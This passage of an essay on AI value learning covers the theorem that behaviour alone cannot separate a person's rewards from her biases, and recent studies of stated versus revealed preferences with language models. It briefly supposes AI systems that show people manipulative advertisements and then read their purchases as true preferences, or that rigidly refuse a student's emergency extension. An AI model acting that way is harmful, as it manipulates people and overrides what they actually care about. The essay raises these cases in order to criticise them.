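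| | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent planner, (p_π, 0)** | Nothing, since every act is worth 0 | Follows π whatever she wants |
| **Greedy planner, (p_g, R_π)** | Whatever she does is worth 1, and anything else 0 | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward |
| **Anti-greedy planner, (−p_g, −R_π)** | Whatever she does is worth −1, and anything else 0 | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward |

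On the greedy explanation, for example, silence about the director is worth 1 to the accountant and reporting him is worth 0, only because she stays silent. Anyone who has a program for her behaviour can turn it into any of these pairs by adding a few lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour, because running its planner on its reward produces that behaviour.

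A fourth pair reverses the true explanation, whatever it is. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p as one that treats every reward as p would treat its opposite. Applied to the opposite of what she wants, it therefore gives

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

This pair needs only two more minus signs than the true one, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

They also argue that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the useless ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the case. A long explanation can still be the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour, if that behaviour comes from their wishes and fears. The same reasoning might also count against preferring simple theories in physics, since someone could replace the laws of physics with a single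 law that lists everything that ever happens. Yet physicists do well by preferring simple theories.

The reversed pair survives this objection because it is about as simple as the true pair, however simple that is. Choosing between theories that fit the same behaviour also matters more here than in physics. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Engineers could use either theory and get the same results. Two theories of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour forever, but a machine that acts on the wrong one may ruin her life. A reader of the post adds that a machine might treat someone's coffee drinking as a mistake and help him stop, or treat his avoidance of heroin as a mistake because he would want more once he had tried it.

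### Assumptions a machine could start from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must build in "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The easiest to defend is that people don't generally aim at the opposite of what they want. This assumption excludes the fully reversed pair, and the Boltzmann formula already includes it by not allowing negative β. If β could be −1, the accountant's eight ignored irregularities would show that she valued reporting more. But the assumption doesn't help decide between love of salary and fear.

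Adding known biases one at a time, as Evans and colleagues did, is reasonable when psychologists have studied the bias well. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the list may omit something important. They would rather assume that people sensibly use their limited time and attention, and give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. This approach would excuse a student who rushed past a man in a doorway but count against the accountant, who has had six months to think, even though lack of time was never her main problem.

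A machine could also borrow assumptions from people's shared judgements. We often agree about who is making a mistake, and since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions we did not learn from observation. These are at least the assumptions we use when we say that someone wanted one thing and did another. However, such judgements differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers also disagree about cases like the accountant's, and a machine programmed on R. M. Hare's view could never attribute her silence to weakness of will.

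A wrong assumption may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method based on the wrong model of how people choose still gives a well-defined reward, which need not be the person's own. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), many methods also assume that people behave the same way throughout, even when the methods allow for mistakes. But the accountant may have changed during the two years after the training day.

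When behaviour doesn't reveal what a person values, looking at how their brain works might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds excellent cards at poker and stays in the hand against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that his cards are even better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from her cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would need to know what each part of the program represented, and nobody has worked that out for a human brain.

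### What recent experiments add

Designers can give a machine both a person's words and her choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two. They asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between pairs of gambles and then write instructions for an AI that would choose gambles for them. The participants later made 13 similar choices, and the researchers checked how many of them could be predicted by Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

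| What the AI received | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| **Nothing about the person** | 65% |
| **The person's written instructions** | 71% |
| **Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices** | 73% |
| **The person's 13 choices** | 74% |

Choices have a real but small advantage over instructions, less than half a question out of 13. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices, so the main trouble seems to be that people struggle to describe their preferences, not that words can't convey them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When there was a difference, 56% correctly identified which had served them better, which is not significantly more than chance.

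The bonuses came from small gambles, and participants earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing. They had no moral reason to choose one gamble over another. The experiment also used each person's later choices as the measure of her true preferences. By that standard, a machine that predicted the accountant's silence would be counted as correct, whether she was indifferent to fraud or terrified. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases where people's words and choices differ because of temptation or the wish to look good, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

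The way companies train their models may already affect which evidence the models follow. When given instructions and past choices that pointed to different gambles, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If models also differed in this way on moral questions, two machines could read the same record and reach different conclusions about the accountant, one relying on what she said and the other on what she did.

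A language model may also be able to predict some human preferences without information about the individual. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, work and family. They asked 2,907 Americans which life they would prefer for themselves, analysed 29,748 of their choices, and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs. The correlation between two people's choices was 0.22, meaning they agreed 61% of the time. The correlation between a person's choices and GPT-5.4's was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned before answering.

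GPT-5.4 did better than another person partly because it was more consistent. People who saw the same pair again about four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for such noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

This is impressive, because the survey results were not public when the researchers tested the model. But the respondents did not have to live the lives they chose, and the researchers can't be certain whether GPT-5.4 recovers people's preferences or reproduces their biases. The model was no better at matching individuals when it knew their age, sex, family situation and answers to eight questions about their attitudes. Such a model might help to estimate how many accountants say they would put honesty before their jobs, but it would be much less help in deciding whether a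 particular accountant is one of them.

### Whether preferences can stand in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a machine that knew exactly how the accountant ranks her options would not know her values. The ranking shows that she prefers silence to reporting but not why, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation. They think people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. Some of these values may not fit on one scale. A person who must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may neither prefer one nor find them equally good, but a function that gives each life a single number must score one higher or both the same. A reward that the machine adds up moment by moment also cannot easily represent a promise, unless the machine's description of the present includes what the person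 promised earlier.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The accountant would first judge each option separately for honesty, her son's safety and so on, then weigh these judgements against one another where she can, and then act. A machine could use this model to distinguish an accountant who puts her son first from one who decides to report but loses her nerve. It would still have to infer the stages from what she says and does, so the problem of rival explanations would remain. They suggest that language models' knowledge of how people use words like "honest" could help.

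Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 articles about aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility. These figures may overstate how common such practices are, because the researchers collected articles that cited at least one of four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. The readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether an article defined values, when chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement.

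In a 2023 article quoted by Smart and colleagues, Burns and colleagues assume that researchers can align a very capable AI well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving "hard philosophical questions of human values". That is sensible if the aim is to prevent disasters that nearly everyone would reject, but it doesn't help a machine that has to determine whether the accountant values honesty.

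Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) give a more moderate reply in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They say the review describes a pattern in its sample, not every approach, and that preferences can be evidence about values without being interchangeable with them. They imagine a teacher who has always refused to extend deadlines for the sake of consistency. While the teacher is away, an AI assistant refuses an extension to a student with a family emergency. The assistant has followed every precedent, but the teacher would have cared more about the student than about the rule.

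Asking people to name their values does not settle what they value, because people can mean different things by the same word. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. An accountant who says she values honesty might mean that she would expose a fraud, or only that she would never sign a false statement herself.

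One could instead keep preferences as the measure and discard those that come from fear, ignorance or pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences alone can't show which of them are authentic, so this approach requires outside judgements about what is good for people. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leads to a similar conclusion. Someone has to decide whether the accountant's fear is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it, because her behaviour is consistent with both.

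### Performing for a machine

Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that their later choices would test the AI, because they might then have chosen gambles to match their own instructions. Even so, participants had little reason to mislead the AI, since it would choose gambles for them and they would do better if its choices matched their preferences. The accountant would have the same reason to be open with an assistant that worked only for her. But if her employer used the AI to decide whom to promote, she would have a reason to act in ways that made her look good, as people do in front of human judges.

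The machine could try to allow for this by assuming that she wants to look honest. But then everything she does while she knows it is watching has another possible explanation, and the machine would also have to assume how much she cares about its verdict.

The machine may also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products. A program that rewarded staff for reporting small irregularities might soon lead many of them to act as if they cared about honesty. If the company announced that the program also looked for copied invoices, employees who cared nothing about fraud would start copying invoices onto memory sticks.
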